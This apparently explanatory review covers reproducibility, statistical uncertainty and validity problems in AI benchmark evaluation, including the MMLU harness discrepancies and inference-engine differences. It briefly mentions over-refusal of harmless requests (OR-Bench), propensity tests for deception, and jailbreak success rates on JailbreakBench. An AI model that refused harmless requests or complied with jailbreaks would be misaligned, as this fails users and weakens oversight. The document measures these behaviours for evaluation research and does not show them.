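# Reproducibility and Coverage Problems in AI Model Evaluation

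## What an AI evaluation is and what it means to reproduce one

An AI evaluation is a systematic test of an AI model or system, with a stated method and a result. Most published results are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. One model can get very different scores on what looks like the same benchmark. For example, LLaMA 65B, a 65-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023, has two published scores on the MMLU benchmark, 63.7% and 48.8%. Both scores come from the same model and the same questions.

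MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions with four options each. They cover 57 subjects, among them elementary mathematics, US history, computer science and law, as Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes it. Pure guessing yields about 25%. In 2023 users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that the company Hugging Face ran, noticed that LLaMA scored much lower there than in the paper that had introduced it. The company's staff traced the cause and published their findings as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

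### Three ways to give the same test

A harness is the software that runs a benchmark on a model and grades the answers. The leaderboard used one from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. LLaMA's developers had instead adapted the original code by MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley. Hugging Face added a third harness, Stanford's HELM, and tested eight models with all three.

The prompts (the text the model receives) differed only slightly. Berkeley's code starts with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on a subject such as US foreign policy, then gives the question and the four options. HELM keeps that line and adds "Question:" before the question. The EleutherAI harness left out the opening line and added "Question:" and "Choices:". All three put five solved examples before each question to give the model a pattern to follow.

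The larger difference lay in how each program decided what the model had answered. A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. There are several ways to get from those probabilities to a choice among A, B, C and D:

- Berkeley's code looks only at the probabilities of the four letters and takes the highest, whatever else the model might have preferred to write.
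- HELM lets the model produce its next token and checks whether that is the right letter.
- The EleutherAI harness, in its version of January 2023, computed the probability of each complete answer, letter and wording together. It did this by adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities, log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ, with the option of dividing by n so that length would matter less.

An invented example shows how these rules can score the same model differently. Suppose the right answer is B, and the model gives a probability of 0.30 to the stray word "Zygote", 0.25 to "B", 0.10 to "A" and very little to "C" or "D". Berkeley's code marks the model correct, because B is more probable than the other three letters. HELM marks it wrong, because the model would have written "Zygote". Now suppose that, after the corresponding letter, the model gives the text of option B a probability of 0.01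 and the text of option A 0.05. Multiplying the letter and text probabilities gives 0.0025 for B and 0.005 for A, so the EleutherAI harness records A as the answer and marks the model wrong.

These are the results for five of the eight models, in per cent:

| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | EleutherAI harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
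| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The EleutherAI harness scored LLaMA 65B 15 points lower than Berkeley's code and HELM did, but it scored GPT-NeoX 20B, which was close to guessing under those two programs, about 7 points higher. It also ranked Falcon 40B first, while the other two ranked LLaMA 65B first. Berkeley's code and HELM mostly agree, probably because a model rarely writes anything other than a letter after five solved examples.

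A bug may have caused part of the gap. A user in the leaderboard's discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* reported a fault in how the harness version then in use tokenized text, and estimated that a later version would raise LLaMA-based models' scores by around five points on average. While Hugging Face was still investigating, EleutherAI's contributors rewrote the MMLU test to match the original code, and the leaderboard began rerunning its models. Hugging Face did not name any of the three methods as correct. Comparing only the four letters elicits the best performance from many models, but it also helps weak ones by ruling out every other response.

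### The parts of an evaluation

The LLaMA scores diverged because the prompts and scoring rules differed. Other parts of an evaluation can also change a score, and a reader who sees only "MMLU: 63.7" doesn't know how any of them were set. Scores from nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 percentage points, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

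One of them is the model version. Developers often update a model without changing its name, so a test repeated months later may be run on a different version. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, cite a model that appears in different sources as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", of which only "gpt-4-0613" identifies a dated release.

A benchmark's items are its individual questions or tasks, and two evaluators may not use the same ones. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of competition problems, to a run on a smaller selection called MATH-500. The selection can also change by accident. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) found in *Every Eval Ever* that two runs of the same HELM recipe drew different items because the rows of the source data had changed order.

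Generation settings govern how the model writes its answer. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero it always picks the most probable one, and at higher values it sometimes picks others. An output limit caps the length of the response, and a model that reaches the cap before stating its answer usually gets no mark. Recent models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. More effort generally helps but costs more, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI. The guide also warns that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, because providers process many users' requests in batches and the batching affects the result.

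That variation arises in the inference engine, the software that runs a trained model and produces its output, and in the service around it. Two companies may offer the same model with different limits on text length, or one may have quantised it (stored its numbers at lower precision to save memory). Engines also have bugs. The International Network advises evaluators to compare a few early results with published scores to catch a badly served model. This is sensible, but it requires a comparable published score, and in 2023 LLaMA 65B had two different published scores.

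The scoring rule turns outputs into a number, and different rules can share a name. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text (lower is better), is exp(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction loss over the text and N is the text's length. Some programs count that length in tokens and others in words. For Llama-2-7B and one standard text, Batzner and colleagues got 5.47 by the token count and 8.79 by the word count, from the same L. When no formula fits, as with essays or advice, human raters or a second language model grade the output, and the score can then vary with the grader.

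AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, add a scaffold, which is the program around the model that gives it tools and memory and lets it take repeated steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a test of an agent always tests the scaffold and model together, so a better scaffold can raise the score even if the model is unchanged. The terms are easy to confuse because Anthropic calls the scaffold an "agent harness" and the testing software an "evaluation harness". Each attempt at a task is called a trial, and evaluators usually run several because an agent may succeed on one and fail on the next.

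### Reproducing a score and trusting it

Scientific fields use "reproducible" and "replicable" in contradictory ways, so the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defined both terms. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. In AI evaluation, a score is reproducible if the same model, test and settings yield it again, and a finding is replicable if new items, or an independent implementation of the test, lead to the same conclusion.

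By these definitions, the LLaMA case was strictly a failure of replication, not reproducibility. LLaMA 65B scored higher than Falcon 40B with Berkeley's code and with HELM, but lower with an independent implementation of the same test. The results should still be reproducible, because Hugging Face published the exact version of each program and comparing probabilities involves no random sampling. Anyone who runs the old EleutherAI version should get about 48.8 again.

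GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, has a similar weakness for another reason. Its scores are much the same on a rerun, but models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*, take this as a likely sign of contamination, which means that test items or their answers were in a model's training data. Conversely, two agents run at a high temperature will never repeat a transcript word for word, but one may still beat the other on every new set of tasks.

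Neither property establishes construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues define it as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon being tested. They split a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems from school mathematics, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. They judge it generally valid for school mathematics but much less clear as evidence of "logical reasoning". A perfectly reproducible test can still lack construct validity. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a high score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. Anthropic describes a case where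 the grading was at fault. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the benchmark counted the task as failed and would do so on every rerun.

More realistic tests are often valid but not reproducible. For example, researching a question on the live web is close to the work people want an agent to do, but the web changes, so nobody can repeat last month's test exactly.

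A well-designed benchmark can also stop being informative through saturation, when the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. According to Anthropic, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, rose from 40% to over 80% within a year.

Coverage describes which models, abilities, risks, languages and social effects the whole body of tests examines, and who does the testing. A mathematics benchmark in English may be reproducible and valid without showing how a model performs in Swahili or whether it will help someone write malware. A safety suite might report a score for every known risk but base each score on four badly worded questions. Coverage of models is narrow. In the results that Batzner and colleagues collected, five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems.

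### What evaluators test, and for whom

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. Safety evaluations concern harm, and the International Network distinguishes several types. Safeguard tests check whether a user can get around a model's protections. Propensity tests measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceptively. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have, for example, only a search engine. Safety and capability evaluations overlap, since a test of hacking skill is a capability test that evaluators often run for safety reasons. Social-impact evaluations examine effects on people and society, such as unequal performance across groups, loss of privacy or energy use. Automated grading suits capability tests best, and the International Network's guide mostly covers these tests, while other documents cover safeguards, propensity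 and uplift.

Any of these tests can be first-party (run by the model's developer), third-party (run by someone independent of the developer), or a joint effort. A developer has an interest in a good result, but it also has access that outsiders lack. For example, companies that sell a model only as an online service do not always reveal its token probabilities, and an outsider cannot apply Berkeley's MMLU method without them.

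Developers use the scores to steer their work and to advertise it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. Buyers consult scores when choosing a product, and researchers use them to support claims about progress. Regulators also rely on them. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk. But consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency. The latest work of the EvalEval Coalition, a research community that studies and documents AI evaluations, grew out of "Evaluating Evaluations", a workshop it held on such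 problems at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024.

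## What a score can support: statistics and validity

Even when two evaluators use the same settings, a benchmark score depends on which questions the benchmark's creators happened to include. Another set of equally hard questions would produce a somewhat different score. AI developers have mostly ignored this sampling error. As Miller observed in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), the usual practice is to print the highest score in bold, often without testing whether the lead could be due to chance.

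Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an imaginary, unlimited pool of similar questions. The benchmark score is an estimate of the model's average score over the whole pool, which is what people want to know.

### The error of one score

The standard error measures how far a score typically lands from the true average. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average.

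If model A gets 71 of 198 test questions right (35.9%) and model B gets 66 right (33.3%), the standard error for A is √(0.359 × 0.641/198), or about 3.4 percentage points, and B's is nearly the same. The 95% confidence interval for A runs from 29.2% to 42.5%.

These figures measure uncertainty about how a model would do on questions the test did not include. Even if Model A's score were perfectly reproducible, with exactly 71 right on every rerun, the standard error would still be 3.4 points. The standard error also does not account for a change of harness. MMLU has more than 10,000 questions, so LLaMA 65B's sampling error on it is under half a point, yet its two published scores are 15 points apart.

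A score has a second source of error when the model can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's notation, the variance of the score over n questions (the square of its standard error) is (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n, where x is the model's average score on a question and σ² is the variance of its scores on that question. Asking every question K times and averaging the results divides the second term by K but does not change the first. If a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

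Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove prediction noise, although it takes less compute than repeating the questions. Suppose that on a true/false test the model's chances of success are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero each chance becomes either 0 or 1, so their variance, Var(x), triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance with one answer per question is 1/4 in both cases, but at temperature zero repeating the questions no longer reduces it.

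### Comparing two models

If two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). For A and B this is 4.8 points, almost twice the gap of 2.5 points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −6.8 to +11.9 points, so B could easily be the better model.

How large a test would settle the matter? Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of questions needed is then

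n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

where δ is the gap and V is the variance of the difference on a single question. Without pairing, V is p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B), which is 0.452 here. With δ = 0.0253, each model would have to answer about 5,570 questions, 28 times as many as the test contains.

A paired comparison is more precise because both models answered the same questions, and some questions are hard for almost any model. Subtracting B's result from A's on each question cancels this shared difficulty, which reduces V by twice the covariance between the two sets of scores. Suppose that A and B both got the same 51 questions right, A alone got another 20 and B alone another 15. The standard error of the difference falls from 4.8 to 3.0 points, and the number of questions needed falls to about 2,170. The gap is still within the noise, but the test is considerably more informative without any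 additional questions. The totals 71 and 66 are not enough for this calculation, which requires knowing which questions each model got right.

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark. The figure comes from a favourable case, where detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions with paired scores, a correlation of 0.5 between the models and no prediction noise. Under similar assumptions, the smallest gap that evaluators can reliably detect on a 198-question test is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

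### Related questions and small tests

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption because they include several questions about one text or translations of one problem into many languages. A model that misunderstands a text will probably get several questions about it wrong, so each extra question about that text adds less information than a question about a different text would.

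The usual measure of this loss is the design effect, the factor by which the variance grows. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. The variance is unchanged when ρ is 0 and grows m-fold when ρ is 1, because each group then counts as a single question. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds up the correlations observed within groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%.

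Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by drawing many small tests from larger pools. A small mathematics model answered problems from GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school mathematics template. Across tests of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the test used 10 variants from each of 10 templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so by the design-effect formula the 100 problems in the 10-template tests were worth about 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals for those tests contained the true score only 51% of the time.

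Clustered methods also perform poorly here, because ten templates give little information about how much templates vary. A method that resampled whole templates from the test reached only 85% coverage. Qiu got close to 95% by estimating ρ from other data in advance. In SWE-bench Verified, the groups are code repositories, and grouping matters much less. There, 40 tasks from two repositories give about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

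Confidence intervals are also less reliable on small tests. The 1.96 in the formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that many newer benchmarks are too small for this, since expert-written tasks are expensive. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its true accuracy is certain. In simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often on smaller tests.

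They recommend two replacement intervals for a single model's score. The Wilson interval computes the error at each possible true accuracy instead of at the observed score. A simple Bayesian interval starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and updates on the results. For a score of 20 out of 20, both intervals have a lower end of about 84%. For model A's 71 out of 198, the Wilson interval is 29.5% to 42.7%, almost the same as the earlier interval. The correction therefore matters mainly for very small tests and scores near 0 or 100%.

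Paired comparisons can be unreliable even on a test of 198 questions. Suppose A alone had been right on five questions and B alone on none. The paired formula would give a standard error of 1.1 points, making A's lead statistically significant. But if the models were equally good, all five questions would still favour the same model one time in sixteen. For paired and clustered data, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian models that build in the pairing or the groups. Their main simulations give these methods some advantage, because the simulated accuracies follow the distribution that the methods assume, but Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones when that assumption failed.

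### Item response theory

A percentage gives every question the same weight. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from psychological and educational testing, instead estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test-taker together. In its simplest form, the probability that a model with ability θ gets an item of difficulty b right is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

When a model's ability (θ) equals an item's difficulty (b), the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. A common extension multiplies (θ − b) by a discrimination value, which is high for items that sharply separate strong models from weak ones.

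To fit these values, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, and enter 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Software then searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the table most probable. It estimates both together because an item's difficulty depends on which models solved it and a model's ability on which items it solved. The results put models that answered different but overlapping sets of items on a common scale. They also show where a test leaves room for models to improve. Batzner and colleagues fitted an IRT model to several datasets and found that items from Wordle Arena, a word-puzzle test, were generally harder and more varied in difficulty than those in GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. They expect GPQA to saturate sooner.

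Item-level results can also reduce the number of questions a test needs. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimates a model's score on the full MMLU benchmark from 100 selected questions, with an average error below 2%. A random sample of 100 questions would have a standard error of nearly 5 points. One way to choose the questions is to find those whose results predict the results on others, but this can fail for a model that specialises in one field and so has an unusual pattern of strengths.

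None of this is possible with only the average score. IRT also makes several assumptions:

- A single ability drives performance on all the items. Multidimensional versions relax this by estimating several abilities.
- More ability never lowers the chance of success.
- Once ability is accounted for, the answer to one item carries no information about the answer to another. Questions about a shared text often violate this.
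- An item's difficulty is the same for every model. Contamination breaks this assumption, because a leaked question is easy only for the models that trained on it.

Simpler statistics avoid most of these assumptions. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, Jiang and colleagues (2026) computed the correlation across 66 models between success on each of 567 MMLU items and the score on the rest. The correlation was 0.84 for one item and near zero or negative for a few others. Models that did well on the rest of the test did no better on those few items, or did worse. Such items may have a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording, or they may measure a different skill.

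### From a concept to a claim

Sampling theory and IRT can make a score precise without establishing what it measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a measurement supports an inference only when combined with further assumptions. If the model has not seen the test data, and the questions are numerous and drawn independently from one source, a score of 35.9% supports the claim that the model would answer roughly 36% of similar questions correctly. To conclude that the model reasons poorly, one must also assume that the questions require reasoning and that nothing else lowered the model's score.

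One approach adapts a four-step procedure from educational testing. The evaluator states the intended inference, lists the conditions under which it would hold, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. This makes validity a property of an interpretation, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another.

The concept, the task, the metric and the claim form a chain, and it can break at any of its links.

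The concept a benchmark is meant to measure may be too vague to test. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, made this objection to benchmarks that claimed to measure "general" abilities such as language understanding. They argued that no dataset can represent an ability with no stated limits, because any dataset is finite and specific.

A task may measure something other than the ability it is meant to test. Task 15 of bAbI, an older set of reasoning exercises, is meant to test deduction. It gives statements such as "Sheep are afraid of mice" and "Jessica is a sheep" and asks what a character is afraid of. Jiang and colleagues grouped the items by which models got them right, and items in the same group mostly had the same correct answer. All the items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all those with the answer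 "wolf" fell into another. The models apparently differed partly in their tendency to name certain animals. For example, a model might answer "wolf" because wolves are frightening, without deducing anything.

The metric may reward the wrong thing. One test in the DecodingTrust suite gives models details such as a person's age, education, race and gender, has them predict whether the person earns over $50,000, and compares the predictions across groups. A model with more knowledge of real income inequality may show larger gaps and so get a worse fairness score. A single average also hides which kind of error a model makes when a test, such as WildJailbreak, mixes harmful requests that the model should refuse with harmless ones that it should answer.

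Finally, the claim may go beyond what the test covered. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts. Its scores can show that one forecasting method is more accurate than another, but a government choosing a system also needs to know whether the scores reflect the consequences of wrong forecasts. People can also conclude too much from low scores. In the Fragile Families Challenge, every model predicted young people's life events poorly, and some researchers wondered whether such events are fundamentally unpredictable. To conclude that, they would first have to rule out a small sample and missing data on important causes as explanations.

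### What BBQ measures

BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The options are John, Maria and "not answerable". The correct answer is "not answerable", because the text gives no information about strength. A model that relies on the stereotype that men are stronger would choose John.

Desai, Truong and colleagues point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) that a model that reads carelessly might also choose John. Conversely, a model with a strong stereotype may recognise the trick and choose "not answerable", in which case its skill at spotting unanswerable questions would be mistaken for a lack of bias.

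Desai and colleagues applied two ideas from psychology to AI benchmarks. Convergent validity means that tests of the same concept agree, and discriminant validity means that they agree less with tests of other concepts. The group ranked 53 models on each of 56 benchmarks and measured how closely the rankings matched. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks. The average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23.

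A separate analysis, *BenchMIRT*, from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, gave a similar result. It applied multidimensional IRT to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using information about what each benchmark was for. The analysis found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning. BBQ aligned much more strongly with reasoning than with safety.

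This is good evidence that BBQ accuracy depends heavily on reasoning, but it does not prove that BBQ contains no information about bias. Stronger models might be both better at reasoning and less biased, and Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability in their correlations. The other bias benchmarks are also a poor standard for judging BBQ, because they often give conflicting results. BBQ's rankings for gender bias were closer to its own rankings for racial bias than to another benchmark's rankings for gender bias. "Bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies. BBQ also produces a separate bias score, but this finding concerns accuracy, which developers report more often. Accuracy on BBQ is frequently the only bias result in a commercial model release, and a rise from one model to the next could come entirely from better reading comprehension.

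The way a benchmark scores answers can affect how it ranks models more than its subject does. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared score format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Some safety benchmarks did better. For example, OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, matched other tests of over-refusal far better than any capability tests.

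### Validity first or documentation first

Researchers disagree about what to fix first in AI evaluation, and one side starts with validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls it "the foundational criterion for any measurement system". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the main reason: a benchmark can yield the same score every time and still miss much of what it is meant to measure. If BBQ accuracy mostly reflects reading skill, publishing the settings and logs of every run would not change that. On this view, benchmark creators should first define the concept they want to measure and show that their tasks capture it. Desai and colleagues add that without a precise definition, nobody can tell a faulty measurement from a disagreement about what the word means.

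The other side replies that validity is an empirical question and that the evidence is usually missing. Jiang and colleagues argue that nobody can assess claims of validity without item-level data, meaning the questions, test conditions, responses and individual scores. Every evaluation generates this data, but evaluators routinely discard it after computing the average. The bAbI problem, for instance, can't be seen in a total score. Missing settings can also distort a study of validity. On four free-response benchmarks, Desai and colleagues obtained rankings that barely resembled HELM's, probably because HELM shows models solved examples and their study did not. They dropped those benchmarks, but without HELM's records to compare against, they might have mistaken a formatting problem for a fault in the tests.

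Published test questions can end up in training data. Jiang and colleagues respond that a public record helps developers filter those questions out and helps outsiders detect contamination, and that evaluators can hold some items back or release them after a delay. This only partly answers the concern, because withholding items also postpones the outside checks that the data are supposed to allow. The objection that publishing takes extra work is weaker, because the responses already exist and mainly need to be converted, checked and uploaded.

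For benchmarks already in use, disclosure is the better first step. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips to collect their results, and other evaluators had probably generated many similar results without releasing them. For a new benchmark, defining the concept has to come first, because publishing data later can't fix questions that never tested the intended concept.

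## Experiments that run the same test twice

The standard error of a score describes how much the score would vary with a different set of questions. It doesn't include variation caused by the software and settings that turn a model's output into a score. To measure that variation, researchers rerun the test with the same model and questions but change one part of the setup.

### Length limits, prompts and formulas

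A simple setting can greatly change a model's score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions several times, changing only the maximum answer length. The model scored 93.2% with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, 51.6% with 256, and 0.08% with 8. At 256 tokens, 59% of the answers reached the limit, many of them before stating a result.

Verma also scored one saved set of answers with three rules for finding the final number in the text. Taking the last number gave 90.4%, accepting only a number after a set marker gave 87.9%, and a loose search for certain phrases or an equals sign gave 54.6%. An evaluator can easily detect both problems by counting how many answers reached the limit and reading a few that the program marked wrong.

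The format of the prompt also affects scores. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, cite earlier experiments in which changes to spacing, capitalisation and separators alone moved accuracy by more than 70 percentage points on some benchmarks. They also ran a small Llama model with and without LangChain, a popular program that prepares prompts and sends them to the model. The weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the underlying software were the same in both cases, but LangChain's handling of the prompt changed the scores by 4.9 points on average.

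Sometimes only the final formula differs, as with the two versions of perplexity, exp(L/N), in which N counts either tokens or words. Batzner and colleagues compared them on two models:

| Model | Perplexity by tokens | Perplexity by words | Implied tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 | 1.28 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 | 1.05 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. For Llama-2-7B, the logarithms of the two perplexities are 1.70 (the loss per token) and 2.17 (the loss per word). The total loss L is the same in both, so dividing the loss per word by the loss per token gives the number of tokens per word.

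Researchers often use perplexity to measure how much compression has damaged a model. If a researcher computed the compressed Llama-2-7B's perplexity per word but took the original model's per-token perplexity from another paper, perplexity would appear to rise from 5.47 to 8.79 even if compression had done no damage. The choice of unit also affects comparisons between models, because each model splits text into tokens differently. OPT's perplexity is twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times Llama's per word.

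### Five engines and a reference

Inference engines ought to be interchangeable, since they all perform the same calculation with the same weights. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five widely used engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama), using Hugging Face's standard library, transformers, as the reference. They ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on GSM8K, the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the factual questions of SimpleQA Verified and the programming tasks of LiveCodeBench.

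They removed as many other differences as they could. Every run used the same type of chip, 16-bit numbers and identical prompts, and the engine processed one question at a time. The models used greedy decoding, that is, a temperature of zero. Pape and colleagues repeated every configuration with twelve random seeds (starting values for a random number generator). Apart from SimpleQA, most configurations gave exactly the same score all twelve times, so these scores were perfectly reproducible on a given engine. Between engines they could differ a lot. These are the GSM8K scores of four of the models, in per cent:

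| Engine | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.5 | 84.2 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| llama.cpp | 78.2 | 84.2 | 90.5 | 91.7 |
| LMDeploy | 73.5 | 84.5 | 90.5 | 91.8 |
| Ollama | 61.9 | 74.3 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| SGLang | 78.2 | 84.2 | 90.5 | 91.7 |
| vLLM | 78.3 | 83.9 | 90.5 | 91.7 |
| Highest minus lowest | 16.6 | 10.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

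The main result is the 16.6-point spread for the DeepSeek model, a small model trained to reason at length. Most of that spread comes from one engine, Ollama. Without it, the DeepSeek scores span 4.9 points and the Llama scores 0.7. The two Qwen models' scores barely varied on this benchmark, but on GPQA even the larger model had a spread of 5.3 points.

Ollama is built on llama.cpp, which came within 0.3 points of the reference on three of the four models and was 0.4 points away on the fourth, Qwen3 4B. The core calculation is therefore unlikely to be the problem. Pape and colleagues instead point to two default settings. Ollama added a start-of-text marker to each prompt, even in a mode meant to leave the prompt unchanged, and this apparently duplicated a marker that was already there. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. This is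 a bad default for mathematics, where a solution has to repeat the same numbers.

Removing the marker alone raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty alone raised it by 11.7. The two gains add up to more than the whole gap, so they probably overlap. LMDeploy had inserted the same marker for this model, and removing it raised the score from 73.5% to 78.2%. That leaves the reference and every engine except Ollama within 0.3 points of one another. Nearly all of the spread on GSM8K therefore came from defaults that users can correct once they know about them.

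A score can also hide how many individual answers changed. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model gave a different final answer on Ollama than on the reference for 27.4% of the questions, or about 361. The drop in the score accounts for only 219 of these. The other 140 or so changes either offset one another or replaced one wrong answer with another.

The spread also appeared in other setups. It was 17.2 points on a different type of chip, and it stayed about the same when the models sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.7. With four questions per batch, a setting that Ollama and llama.cpp did not support, the DeepSeek scores still spanned 4.6 points.

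The choice of engine also affected safety results on JailbreakBench, which measures how often adversarial prompts get a model to comply with harmful requests. The attacks' success rate against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points across engines. Llama 3.1 8B resisted consistently. On vLLM, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Llama and 51.8% of the time against the DeepSeek model. Pape and colleagues traced causes only for GSM8K and GPQA, so it is unclear whether the same defaults explain the variation in jailbreak success.

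### How rounding changes an answer

Correcting the defaults does not make the engines identical, because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, the usual 16-bit format can store only even whole numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. But if a program adds the two ones first and then adds the result to 2,048, it gets 2,050.

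Running a language model involves billions of such additions, and engines order them differently for speed. With prefix caching, for example, the engine stores its work on text that several prompts share, which divides the calculation differently and so changes the rounding. Pape and colleagues compared the engines' calculations layer by layer and found that small differences built up through the model, with no single faulty step.

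Rounding differences between engines are usually harmless. But suppose that partway through a solution the model gives "so" and "then" almost the same probability. A tiny rounding difference can put "so" ahead in one engine and "then" ahead in another. Because each engine computes the next token from the text so far, the two continue from different texts. The solutions may take different steps, and one may contain a mistake. Tokens can also tie exactly. In that case, the transformers library always picks the token with the lowest number in the model's vocabulary, while LMDeploy's parallel calculation picked one arbitrarily.

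Such changes are common even within one engine. Verma changed only the attention backend, the routine that computes how each token relates to the others, and got different text on 39% to 55% of the prompts.

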